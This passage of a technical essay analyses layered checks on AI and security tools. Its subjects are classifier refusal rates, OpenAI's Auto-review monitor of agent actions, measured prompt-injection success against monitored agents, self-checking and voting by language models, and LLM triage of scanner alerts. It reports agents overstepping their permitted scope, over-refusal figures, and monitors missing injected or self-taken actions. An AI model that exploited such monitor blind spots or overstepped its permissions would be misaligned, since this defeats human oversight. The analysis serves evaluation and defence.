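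Anthropic's summary of this work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports a much larger improvement, an 87% drop in refusals. This compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% that the original *Constitutional Classifiers* paper measured on an earlier deployment. But the 0.38% was an increase in refusals, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries refused. Compared with the oldest system in the table, refusals fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, or by about 32%. The summary also describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, although that figure includes any refusals of harmful ones.

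### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's Auto-review, released in April 2026, uses Codex's sandbox in place of a quick check, so a second agent reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, these include blocked network requests, edits outside permitted folders and visits to new websites. The reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, its commands and their results. It can also look up missing facts without changing anything. It therefore has more evidence than auto mode's classifier, which doesn't see command results, but it is also more exposed to instructions an attacker has hidden in those results.

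As in any cascade, the reviewer can't catch actions that never reach it. Wu and colleagues left Auto-review out of their comparison because most of the harm in their tests happened inside the area where Codex may act without review. The sandbox can also send the reviewer too many routine requests. To reduce these, OpenAI advises users to permit particular folders or narrowly defined commands. A rule that permits every command starting with "python" would remove most of the protection, because a Python program can do almost anything.

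Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of escalated requests in a sample of internal traffic from March 2026. It is tempting to conclude that the false positive rate was 0.9%, but an approval rate doesn't show which denials were wrong. A reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. In 10,000 requests, an approval rate of 99.1% means 90 denials, which could arise in very different ways:

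| Harmful requests | Correct denials | False alarms | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 81 | 0.81% | 10% |
| 50 | 45 | 45 | 0.45% | 50% |
| 100 | 90 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

In all three cases the reviewer has a recall of 90%. Users had already approved every request in the sample, which makes the higher counts of harmful requests less likely but doesn't rule them out. The 0.9% is a flag rate, so it is best read as an upper limit on the false positive rate for this traffic.

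OpenAI measured recall separately, mostly on synthetic cases. Auto-review denied 90.3% of actions in which an agent had overstepped. It also denied 99.3% of actions that resulted from injected instructions to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. That figure fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues attribute most of the additional misses to cases that weren't serious enough to deny. If so, those cases were mislabelled, and the true recall is higher.

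Auto-review also scored 96.1% on the hard version of MonitoringBench. The score counts a run as a success if the reviewer would reject any action in it, so the reviewer has several chances to catch each case. OpenAI doesn't report the comparable figure for false alarms, which is the share of harmless runs with at least one denial.

These results can't show whether Auto-review is better than auto mode. Auto-review missed 9.7% of synthetic cases of overreach and auto mode missed 17% of real ones, but the synthetic cases may have been easier to catch. The two companies' false alarm figures also cover different kinds of action.

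Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, which tested resistance to injected instructions in July 2026. Each model faced 720 attacks. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 42 succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But the Claude models resisted nearly every attack with auto mode off, so the test provides little evidence about auto mode's classifier. Without Auto-review, 137 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so the reviewer reduced successful attacks by about 69%, well below the 99.3% recall in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. Anthropic reported no false alarm rates from the comparison.

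## Having a model check its own findings

The same model can do both the first pass and the second. In auto mode, for instance, the quick check and the careful check use the same model with different final instructions. A self-check takes little work to set up, because the model already has access to the code and instructions for the task. However, the model may repeat its first mistake when it checks its own findings.

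In the earlier website example, a detector raises a false alarm because it misses a check in another file that rejects dangerous file names. Developers can give the model another chance to find that check by asking it to reconsider, taking a vote among several verdicts, starting again in a fresh context or telling it to refute the finding.

### Asking the model to reconsider

The simplest procedure takes place in the original conversation:

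1. The model reports the finding and explains its reasoning.
2. The program asks the model to review its answer and correct any mistakes.
3. The model confirms or withdraws the finding, and the program uses the revised answer.

Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction when a model checks its own findings without new evidence. Early results were discouraging. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023) traced this to trouble finding the mistake, since models could correct an error once they knew where it was. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that challenging a model's answers lowered its performance.

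Later results are more mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports significant gains from self-correction, which were steadier when the model could consult outside sources. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that the effect depends on the task.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula that helps explain the disagreement. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils:

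Change in accuracy = (1 − initial accuracy) × recovery rate − initial accuracy × harm rate

On a set of yes/no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B got 89.3% right at first. When asked to reconsider, it corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. But it had started with far more right answers than wrong ones, so it fixed 122 answers and got 159 newly wrong. For the same reason, a self-check is most useful when most alerts are false, and may do more harm than good when most are correct.

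Zhang tested 29 open-weight models, including some trained to reason at length. Accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models on the reading questions, 10 of 28 on arithmetic and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. In a separate test of five prompts on the reading questions, all five lowered average accuracy, and the prompts that pushed hardest for a change lowered it most.

Self-checking had mixed results in models trained to reason. On the arithmetic problems, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved by 6.5 percentage points, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 answers but made 31 correct ones wrong. Many of Phi's reasoning traces hit a length limit, so it might do better with a higher one.

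*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, adds that a model can't fill gaps in its knowledge by criticising its own answers.

### Sampling several verdicts and voting

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may give different verdicts on the same finding. Voting uses this variation:

1. The program gives the model the same finding and code several times, in separate sessions.
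2. The model gives a verdict in each session without seeing the others.
3. The program keeps the finding if enough of the verdicts confirm it.

*What Am I Missing?* (2026) credits the general method, known as self-consistency, to a 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues. Developers have to choose whether a majority of the verdicts must agree or all of them.

Suppose a false finding survives one check with probability 0.3 and a true one with probability 0.9. If three checks are independent, the chances of surviving all three are:

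- False finding: 0.3³ = 0.027
- True finding: 0.9³ = 0.729

The chances of surviving at least two of the three are:

- False finding: 0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.216
- True finding: 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

The table applies these figures to 1,000 findings, of which 100 are true.

| Rule | True findings kept | False findings kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| At least two of three agree | 97 | 194 | 33% |
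| All three agree | 73 | 24 | 75% |

A majority vote removes more false alarms than a single check and keeps more true findings. Requiring a unanimous vote removes far more false alarms, but it also discards 27 of the 100 true findings.

As with combined monitors, these gains disappear if the checks always make the same mistakes. Voting then gives the same result as one check but uses three times the compute.

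Partly shared errors can be almost as bad. Suppose that 225 of the 900 false findings rest on a mistake the model makes every time, while each of the other 675 has a 1 in 15 chance of surviving a check. A single check lets through 270 false findings (225 + 45). Requiring three checks to agree removes nearly all of the 45 but none of the 225, and adding more checks would not remove those either. If the errors on true findings remain independent, 73 true findings survive all three checks, and precision is 73 ÷ (73 + 225), or about 24%. The vote would triple the number of checks and lose 17 more true findings without improving precision.

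In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often models repeat their mistakes. They tested six open-weight models on questions about medical images, then had each model retry the questions it got wrong, without seeing its earlier answer. In 79% of cases, the new answer matched the original error or was compatible with it. The rate could be quite different for larger models reading code, but the result shows that separate sessions do not guarantee independent errors.

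### Rechecking in a fresh context

A model that can see its earlier reasoning may stay too close to it, which is known as anchoring. In the website example, the original explanation might begin by stating that the file name goes straight to the function that opens files. A model that accepts this premise may check every later step without looking for the code that rejects dangerous names. A fresh context removes the explanation:

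1. The program extracts the claim from the report, such as the location of the code and the alleged flaw.
2. It opens a new session without the original conversation or reasoning.
3. The model reads the code, traces the route from source to sink and gives its own verdict.
4. The program keeps the finding only if the model confirms it.

Some anchoring can remain, because the claim itself suggests what the model should find. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that the report may bias a model that judges it, and that invented details are hard to spot without checking the code.

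The direct evidence that a fresh session helps is weak. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code and writing, each with five planted errors. Reviews in the original session had an average F1 score of 27.1 out of 100, compared with 28.6 for the same model in a fresh session, a difference that was not statistically significant. Precision was higher in the fresh session (31.5% against 26.2%) and recall was slightly lower (27.1% against 28.3%). An earlier analysis by Song found a significant benefit, but Song has since excluded one set of reviews because there was no way to confirm that they were unedited model output.

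Song's comparison also changed two things at once, because the reviewer in the fresh session didn't see the original request. The result for repeated review is clearer. A second review in the original session scored only 21.7, significantly below the fresh session's score.

Fresh contexts matter more when a model judges its own actions. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models often rated an action as less risky if they had just taken it in the same conversation. In one test, the bias made a monitor five times more likely to approve a code patch that followed a prompt injection. It causes misses, so removing it would not reduce false alarms.

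Even in a fresh context, a model may favour its own mistakes. When Jin and colleagues had models judge proposed answers in new sessions, the models accepted 71% of the wrong ones. Adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had produced that answer itself.

A narrower question worked better. Jin and colleagues had the model identify a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival, then had a fresh session record that detail without seeing either answer. Basing the verdict on this observation caught 24% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but also overturned 12% of the right ones. For the website, the equivalent question would be whether any code checks the file name before the program opens the file.

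### Telling the checker to refute the finding

A checker can also start from the assumption that the finding is wrong:

1. The program gives the checker the claim and access to the code, but not the argument for the claim.
2. It instructs the checker to look for a reason why the attack would fail, such as a guard that blocks the input.
3. The checker has to support any objection with specific code.
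4. The program discards the finding if the objection holds, and keeps it otherwise.

*OpenAnt* (2026), a system for finding vulnerabilities, tells the model to check its findings by acting as an attacker who has only a web browser. The model can't assume it has administrator passwords or server access. It has to record whether each step of the attack is feasible and what, if anything, prevents it. It also has to try several approaches before ruling out a flaw, because in early experiments the model often missed real flaws when it tried only one.

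*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) used refutation to filter about 171 suspected security flaws. In the first stage, one AI agent argued that a flaw was real, and two others, given only the claim, tried to disprove it. The flaw advanced only if the first agent described a plausible attack and neither opponent found a refutation in the code. Flaws that advanced faced three more opponents, then a practical test and a reviewer from a different model family.

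The process rejected about 135 of the suspected flaws, or 79%. Agarwal didn't measure how many of those were real, so the figure doesn't show how accurate the process was. Agarwal also ran the whole project alone and didn't test the stages separately, so we don't know how much the instruction to refute contributed.

Two of Agarwal's cases show that agreement can be misleading in either direction. Before the process required practical tests, ten reviewing agents unanimously confirmed a weakness in the encryption library OpenSSL that one test showed didn't exist. They all assumed that correctly formatted data meant decryption had recovered the real key. If each had independently had a 30% chance of accepting a false finding, all ten would have accepted it about six times in a million.

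In the other case, the agents unanimously rejected a real flaw in the software library lcms2 because they believed an attacker would need a 174 MB file to trigger it. Another agent, which Agarwal had told to look for other triggers, found a 4.8 KB file that worked, and the flaw later received an official vulnerability number. A checker told to refute a finding may accept the first plausible objection, so its instructions can reduce recall as well as false alarms.

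### Twelve models judging their own reports

The most detailed evidence on current models comes from Galea Curmi and Wilde's *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (October 2026). They ran each of 24 combinations of model and agent software twice on about 150 files from a real program that passes requests to AI models. Its vulnerabilities were not public, so the models could not have memorised reports of them.

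Each model first searched the code for security flaws and ordinary bugs, then rechecked its own reports in a separate session with a fresh context. There it had to try to refute each report. It had to restate the claim, trace the data through the program, look for protections and construct a specific attack. It could read the code but not run it.

A model from a different family then reviewed any finding in the surviving reports that wasn't already on the study's list of known flaws. The researchers also required a working demonstration before counting a new flaw as confirmed. These later checks rejected or left unresolved 5.5% to 34.5% of the distinct security findings, depending on the model. Galea Curmi and Wilde don't report how many findings the reviewing model rejected before the demonstration stage, so the figures don't show the effect of changing the model alone.

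They also reviewed the reports that 12 of the models had discarded in their self-checks. Those models dropped 1,350 reports, 118 of them without recording a verdict. Of the 1,232 explicitly rejected, 680 were later judged true, 541 false and 11 uncertain, so the self-checks had rejected more true reports than false ones.

That comparison overstates the loss, because many of the rejected reports repeated a flaw that the model had kept elsewhere. If we count each flaw once per run, the models kept 3,979 confirmed flaws and rejected 455 others, so the self-checks removed about 10% of the real flaws.

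The benefit was modest. The published rates imply that about 700 unconfirmed findings passed the self-checks in the same runs. If all of those were false, the self-checks removed at most 44% of the false findings and raised precision from roughly 78% to 85%. The estimate is rough because the 541 false reports may include duplicates.

By this estimate, the self-checks removed at most 1.2 false findings for each real flaw they lost. The figure for auto mode's careful check was about 780, assuming one harmful command in 1,000. Much of the difference is due to the base rate. Most reports in this study were already true, so each self-check had few false findings to remove and many real ones it could wrongly reject.

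The results also varied greatly between models. The table's counts of discarded reports include those without a verdict, and its number of unconfirmed findings kept is an estimate from the published rates.

| Model | True reports discarded | False reports discarded | Unconfirmed findings kept | Real flaws kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 3 | about 26 | 98.2% |
| Grok 4.6 | 9 | 0 | about 24 | 96.8% |
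| Claude Opus 5 | 65 | 43 | about 91 | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86 | 122 | about 75 | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 66 | 33 | about 13 | 77.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 rarely discarded a real flaw when checking their own findings, but they also removed almost no false findings. DeepSeek V4 Flash removed many more, but discarded a fifth of its real flaws. This is consistent with a result by Li, cited in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones. The problem identified in 2023 seems to remain for the strongest models in this study, which had few false findings but mostly failed to recognise them as false.

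The study's main scores count only the reports that each model kept. Restoring the real flaws that models had rejected would raise Qwen 3.8's average from 197 confirmed findings per run to about 241, moving it from fifth to third among the 12 models. It would add only 27 flaws to the combined list of 776, because another model had usually kept the same flaw. A team that uses only one model would miss the real flaws that model rejects.

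### Choosing between the same model and another

A different model may not repeat the first model's mistakes, but it also makes new ones. Song compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the test material, with reviews by GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. Of 1,995 false alarms from the other companies' models, 136 claimed that a real feature or tool didn't exist, perhaps because the reviewer's training data didn't include it. Song identified these by keyword and didn't check the classification. On code, Claude's precision was 46.9% in a fresh session, compared with 35.6% for GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 had also received the original request.

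Using two different models made the reviews less alike. When the same model reviewed in two sessions, both sessions found 52% to 62% of the planted errors found by either one. When Claude was paired with another company's model, this overlap was 37% to 46%. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude.

Some of that gain may reflect GPT-5.4's ability, since the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4. The test also counted an error as found if either reviewer reported it, so it measured screening rather than confirmation. Song didn't test how many false alarms a developer would avoid by requiring both reviewers to agree.

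A model from another company isn't a fully independent checker either. Song cites *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of tests. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. The study also found that a model acting as judge marks wrong answers as correct when it shares the mistake, especially if the answers come from a model of the same provider or family. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge.

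As in any cascade, a different model helps only if it rejects false findings that the first one let through. In Agarwal's project, the reviewer from another model family removed only about five false findings that had survived the earlier stages, while a single practical test overturned the unanimous verdict on OpenSSL.

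## Verifying alerts about vulnerable code

A language model is a promising second check on a conventional code scanner's alerts, many of which are false. A model that checks its own findings may repeat its mistakes, but a scanner and a model work so differently that they are less likely to share errors. However, the model also dismisses real defects, and headline results often leave out how many.

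### Why scanners report too much

A static analyser looks for dangerous data flows without running the code. On the website that lets visitors download brochures, it would work roughly as follows:

1. It marks the name that the visitor types as untrusted.
2. It follows that name through the program and marks every value that depends on it.
3. It raises an alert if a marked value reaches a sink, such as the function that opens files, unless the value first passes through a sanitiser. A sanitiser is a step that removes or rejects dangerous input.

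The scanner recognises only the sanitisers that its rules describe, so it may miss a check the company wrote itself. It can also confuse one value with another. In an example from *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026), a program stores a visitor's text under one label and a fixed, safe value under another, then retrieves the safe value and uses it in a system command. Two widely used scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, raised an alert because they didn't distinguish between the labels.

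Other false alarms come from paths the program can never take. In another of Xiong and Zhang's examples, a visitor's text reaches a database query only if 7 × 18 + 106 is 200 or less. The expression equals 232, so the text never reaches the query. In *ZeroFalse*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2025) explain that scanners often treat every path as possible so that they don't miss a real one.

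Scanners tend to make the same mistakes, so running several of them doesn't solve the problem. Xiong and Zhang ran four on the OWASP Benchmark, a public collection of small Java programs, 1,415 with a planted flaw and 1,325 without. Of the safe programs, 1,303 were flagged by at least one scanner. CodeQL, Semgrep and SonarQube all flagged the same 710, so requiring those three to agree would still leave more than half of the false alarms. The fourth scanner, Joern, flagged only 7% of the safe programs but found only 8% of the flaws.

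### Following one alert through triage

Triage means deciding which alerts need action. Suppose a scanner reports that on line 42 of the brochure website's download page, a file path depends on user input. A careful reviewer, human or AI, would take four steps:

1. Gather the data path. The visitor's name for the file enters on line 12, a helper function adds the brochure folder in front of it, and line 42 opens the result.
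2. Look for a guard. The helper function is in another file. It compares the name with a list of published brochures and stops with an error if there is no match.
3. Test whether the dangerous path can occur. The helper skips the comparison when a setting called "preview" is on. The reviewer searches the project and finds that the live website's configuration turns the setting off and that visitors can't change it.
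4. Give a verdict with evidence. The alert is false, and the reviewer cites the comparison and the line of the configuration that keeps it active.

If the reviewer couldn't see the configuration, there would be no basis for calling the alert "real" or "false". OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026) describes an example workflow with a third verdict for such cases. One agent reviews the alert, and a second looks for the strongest evidence against the claim, then chooses "confirmed", "not actionable" or "needs review". If either agent identifies a missing fact that could change the verdict, ordinary code keeps the alert in "needs review", even if the other agent disagrees.

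In one of OpenAI's examples, a program read a login token without checking its signature, but it had first asked another service to verify the token. The agents didn't have that service's code, so they left the alert in "needs review". Keeping unresolved alerts open protects recall, but a person still has to deal with each one.

### Giving the model the alert and its code

The simplest automated check is to give a language model the alert and the nearby code in one prompt and ask whether the alert is real. LLM4SA, introduced by Wen and colleagues in 2024, adds the functions that call the flagged code and those it calls, often hundreds of lines in all. Iranmanesh and colleagues cite its original results on memory-related bugs as 81% precision and 94% recall.

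Du and colleagues tested both approaches on 433 alerts from Tencent, 105 of which were real. The alerts were for using a null pointer, reading or writing beyond the end of an array, and dividing by zero. They also tested LLM4PFA, which some of them had helped to develop. It uses static analysis to collect the conditions that must hold along the path to the suspected bug. An agent then looks up the relevant code and judges whether they can all hold at once.

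Each cell in the table gives the share of false alarms removed, followed by the approximate number of the 105 real bugs dismissed, calculated from the published recall.

| Model | Alert and code only | LLM4SA | LLM4PFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45%, 36 bugs | 84%, 17 bugs | 98%, 26 bugs |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26%, 18 bugs | 89%, 29 bugs | 94%, 13 bugs |
| Qwen3-Coder | 52%, 40 bugs | 96%, 37 bugs | 98%, 22 bugs |
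| DeepSeek-R1 | 29%, 17 bugs | 92%, 15 bugs | 95%, 15 bugs |

Du and colleagues emphasise that LLM4PFA removed 94–98% of false alarms, but it also dismissed 12–25% of the real bugs. The versions that removed the largest share of false alarms also dismissed the most real bugs. GPT-4o removed about 13 more false alarms than Claude Opus 4 and dismissed about 13 more real bugs, so it would be the better choice only if a missed bug did no more harm than a false alarm.

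With Claude Opus 4, LLM4PFA removed about 24 false alarms for each real bug it dismissed. At 10 to 20 minutes per alert, a developer would need four to eight hours to check those 24. Letting the filter dismiss alerts without human review is therefore worthwhile only if a missed bug does less harm than losing those hours. Du and colleagues say companies expect 90% recall, which LLM4PFA didn't reach with any model. They suggest using such a filter to replace one round of manual review, with people still doing the rest.

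The computing cost is small by comparison. LLM4PFA took 13 to 58 seconds and cost $0.0025 to $0.12 per alert. At the highest price, checking all 433 alerts would cost about $52.

A team can also save time without letting the model dismiss any alerts. Du and colleagues report that reading the model's explanation cut the time needed to check an alert from about 10 minutes to about 3. At that rate, people could check all 433 alerts in about 22 hours. If LLM4PFA, using Claude Opus 4, filtered the alerts first, about 112 would remain, and checking them at 10 minutes each would take about 19 hours. The filter would save only three more hours and lose 13 real bugs. This comparison assumes that reviewers don't accept the model's explanation when it is wrong.

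There were also some cases that every method got wrong, so a vote among the methods wouldn't correct those errors. In these cases, the function containing the alert had, on average, 96 more lines and 21 more conditional statements than the dataset average.

### Adding the data path and specific instructions

ZeroFalse, the system that Iranmanesh and colleagues built, gives the model the path that the scanner followed:

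1. CodeQL raises an alert and records each step from source to sink.
2. ZeroFalse collects the code between those steps, including the relevant parts of other functions, and notes where the program might sanitise the data.
3. It adds 10 to 20 rules for that class of vulnerability. They describe risky patterns, safe ones, and operations that people often mistake for sanitisers.
4. The model states whether the alert is false, whether it found a sanitiser, whether an attack is feasible and how confident it is.

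Iranmanesh and colleagues score the filter on how well it detects false alarms, so "recall" is the share of false alarms it removes and "precision" is the share of its dismissals that are correct. A precision of 100% means that the filter dismissed no real defects.

They tested ten models on OpenVuln, a set of 58 CodeQL alerts from seven open-source Java projects. The counts below, for five of the models, are calculated from the published rates.

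| Model | False alarms removed (of 35) | Real defects dismissed (of 23) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 30 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33 | 5 |
| o4-mini | 32 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 | 0 |

GPT-5 has the best result in the table, but 23 real defects are too few to show that it rarely dismisses one. By the rule of three, the true rate of dismissing real defects could be as high as 13%. The alerts are also concentrated in a few projects, and two of these account for 29 of the 35 false alarms. Iranmanesh and colleagues labelled alerts by comparing them with the fix for a published vulnerability, so an alert about a different, undiscovered flaw would probably count as false.

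The models ranked differently on the OWASP Benchmark, where Iranmanesh and colleagues had 525 false alerts and 1,449 real ones. GPT-5 removed 82% of the false alerts but also dismissed about 103 of the real ones. Grok 4 removed 86% of the false alerts and dismissed about 11 real ones.

The extra information usually helped on OpenVuln. Iranmanesh and colleagues compared ZeroFalse with a prompt that contained the alert and five lines of code on either side of each step. With ZeroFalse, GPT-5's F1 score, which here combines the share of false alarms removed with the share of dismissals that were correct, rose from 62 to 96 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 62 to 37 because it dismissed too few alerts. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the path from that of the instructions, because ZeroFalse adds both.

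Even with specific instructions, eight of the ten models scored below 4 out of 100 on F1 for alerts about weak cryptography. Iranmanesh and colleagues write that GPT-5 and Grok 4 maintained high scores on these alerts, but both models scored below 4 in the paper's own figures.

### Letting an agent explore the repository

An agent can look for the missing evidence itself. Xiong and Zhang combined three agent programs, Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent, with three models. Each agent received an alert and access to the code, and had to decide whether the alert was correct.

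The best combination on the OWASP Benchmark was SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4. Before filtering, the scanners flagged 98.3% of the safe programs. A single prompt to Claude reduced that to 23.0%, and the agent reduced it to 6.3%. Xiong and Zhang examined 256 cases in which the agent corrected a mistake from the single prompt. In about half of them, the agent opened a file other than the one with the alert, such as a configuration file or one containing a helper function.

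The same agent dismissed 314 of 1,411 real defects, or 22%. Almost all of these were in a few classes of vulnerability. The agent dismissed 77% of the defects involving weak cryptography and 85% of those involving weak hashing, a related technique that turns data into a fixed-length code. But it dismissed only 7 of about 686 defects, or about 1%, in five classes where untrusted input reaches a command, a query or a web page.

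This is probably because the classes require different kinds of judgment. The agent can tell from the code whether a visitor's text can reach a database query, but whether an old encryption method is acceptable depends partly on security policy, and the agent sometimes treated a real weakness as mere advice on good practice. A company could let the agent dismiss alerts in the first group and have people check the second. The first group contains 618 of the benchmark's 1,325 safe programs, so the agent could still remove many of the false alarms.

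The OWASP programs are artificial, so Xiong and Zhang also tested SWE-agent on 50 CodeQL alerts from five real C and C++ projects. They used versions of the code from 2026, well after Claude's training data ended. Two people labelled the alerts and, after resolving seven disagreements, judged 22 to be false and 28 real.

| Method, all with Claude Sonnet 4 | False alarms removed (of 22) | Real alerts dismissed (of 28) |
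|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 8 | 1 |
| Single prompt with LLM4SA's instructions | 17 | 9 |
| Single prompt with every file the agent had read | 8 | 1 |
| Agent that cannot open other files | 10 | 0 |
| Agent with full access | 21 | 1 |

Adding all the files the agent had read to the single prompt didn't improve the results. The agent seems to have benefited from searching in stages, using each finding to guide the next search, and not just from having more code to read.

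The result is less relevant to vulnerabilities than it looks, because at least 12 of the 22 false alarms were claims that a variable was never used. An agent can disprove such a claim by searching the file for the variable's name, which is much easier than deciding whether an attacker can get past a guard.

A further test on 50 alerts from real Java projects shows that the share of false alarms removed can be a misleading measure. The abstract of *Sifting the Noise* highlights a configuration that identified 93.3% of false alarms. This configuration, OpenHands with GPT-5, dismissed 28 of 30 false alarms in the runs it completed, but it also dismissed 12 of 18 real defects. Aider with Claude Sonnet 4 dismissed 23 of 30 false alarms and 4 of 19 real defects, which would be a better balance for most teams.

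Letting an agent explore the code can also create false alarms. With DeepSeek Chat, a single prompt left 11.2% of the safe OWASP programs flagged, while SWE-agent left 13.1%. Xiong and Zhang found 145 safe programs that the single prompt classified correctly but the agent did not. The agent often drifted from the original alert to other possible problems, such as missing cookie settings or error messages that revealed too much. Some of these might be worth fixing, but they weren't evidence for the alert.

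SWE-agent with Claude cost about $0.15 per alert, compared with $0.05 for Aider with the same model and less than $0.01 for Aider with DeepSeek. All three cost far less than ten minutes of a developer's time, so the number of real defects they dismiss should matter more than their price.

### Judging grouped findings separately

A filter can also lose real defects because of how the scanner groups them. Some scanners test a running website by sending it requests and examining the responses. They may combine dozens of findings into one alert to shorten the list. If an alert contains four real findings and three false ones, a checker that gives one verdict per alert can't remove the false findings without also dismissing the real ones.

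Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, compare this with a separate verdict for each finding, which they call a case. Separate verdicts can always reproduce a group verdict, since the checker can give every finding in the group the same answer. They can also produce results that a group verdict can't, such as removing only the three false findings. The best possible result with separate verdicts is therefore at least as good, although a model that judges each finding badly could still do worse in practice.

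Sun and colleagues prepared 200 test cases on two websites that security trainers use for practice, and 87 of the cases contained a real vulnerability. The scanner Burp Suite reported 70 of the real vulnerabilities and 21 false ones, and grouped these findings into about 30 alerts. All 21 false findings were in about five alerts that also contained real findings.

The study uses two measures:

- False-positive reduction rate = (false findings before filtering − false findings after) ÷ false findings before
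- True positive rate = real findings kept ÷ all real vulnerabilities

With separate verdicts and a prompt that told the model where to look for evidence, the number of false findings fell from 21 to 11, and 54 real findings remained. The two measures were therefore:

- False-positive reduction rate = (21 − 11) ÷ 21 = 47.6%
- True positive rate = 54 ÷ 87 = 62.1%

The second figure includes the 17 vulnerabilities that Burp never reported, so no filter could have raised it above 70 ÷ 87, or 80.5%. Measured only on the 70 that Burp did report, the filter kept 54 and lost 16, or 23%.

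| Method | False findings removed (of 21) | Real findings lost (of 70) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0 | 77% |
| One verdict per alert, best result | 9 | 25 | 79% |
| Separate verdicts, basic prompt | 10 | 22 | 81% |
| Separate verdicts, improved prompt | 10 | 16 | 83% |

Separate verdicts removed only one more false finding than the best group verdicts, but they kept between three and nine more real ones. Because there were so few false findings, the 95% confidence interval for the 47.6% figure runs from 19% to 76%. Sun and colleagues treat the numbers as indicating only direction. The argument about grouping holds whenever real and false findings share a verdict, so it doesn't depend on these numbers.

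Even the best version dismissed more real findings than false ones. The false findings it dismissed all concerned SQL injection, in which an attacker's text changes a database query. Within that class, it dismissed 10 of 12 false findings and 13 of 18 real ones, so it could barely tell them apart. Separating the findings makes it possible for the model to judge each one correctly, but it still needs evidence that distinguishes real findings from false ones.

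### GitHub's check for leaked passwords

Some scanners look for passwords and access keys accidentally left in code. A random-looking string could be a real key or a harmless identifier. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* describes a second pass in which a language model examines how the program uses the string. A string that the program sends to a database or includes in a login request is more likely to be a real key. GitHub gives the model a small selection of such clues, mostly from one file, because whole files or repositories would add cost and irrelevant material.

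GitHub reports that this check reduced false alarms by 75.76%, against a target of 65%. GitHub measured the reduction on alerts that customers had confirmed as false. The article gives the number of these alerts as "hundreds" in the text but 1,500 in a chart.

Testing the check only on false alarms doesn't show how many real secrets it would dismiss. Suppose a scanner raises 1,500 false alerts and 500 real ones, and two filters each remove 75.76% of the false alerts, leaving about 364. The first filter keeps all the real alerts, so precision rises from 25% to 58%. The second dismisses half of them, so precision still rises to 41%, but 250 leaked secrets go unreported.

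GitHub states that detection performance remained strong but gives no figure for it. To measure any loss in detection, GitHub would need to run the check on a second set of alerts that customers had confirmed as real, ideally including secrets in unusual places.

### Confirming a finding by running a test

Running the program can settle questions that reading the code leaves open. A tester copies the program into an isolated environment with no real data or access to outside systems. For the brochure website, the tester could place a harmless marker file outside the brochure folder and check whether the download page ever returns it. The tester should also run the test on a version with a guard known to work. If the test appears to succeed there too, it is detecting something other than the vulnerability.

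A successful test is strong evidence because the program has done what the alert described. The tester still has to confirm that the copy has the same settings as the live system. For example, the brochure page might return the marker file only because the copy has the "preview" setting turned on.

A failed test is much weaker evidence, because it can fail for reasons unrelated to the alert. In four of the cases that Xiong and Zhang examined, the agent wrote a small Java program to check its reasoning, but the test failed because the environment had no Java compiler.

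A test can also trigger a flaw without any sign of it appearing in the response. Sun and colleagues resent the original requests from a scanner, Burp, and gave the model the new responses. The model removed 10 of Burp's 21 false findings, compared with 7 when it read the saved responses. But when they repeated the experiment with another scanner, ZAP, the model dismissed 7 of 55 real findings. In all seven, the website had run a command it shouldn't have, but the response didn't display the command's output. Checking the server for the command's effect might have revealed these flaws.

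Some flaws cannot be verified from the response text. In cross-site scripting, an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser, and the text of a page can look the same whether or not the browser would run that code. The model removed none of Burp's four false findings of this kind. Sun and colleagues conclude that checking for this flaw requires a real browser.

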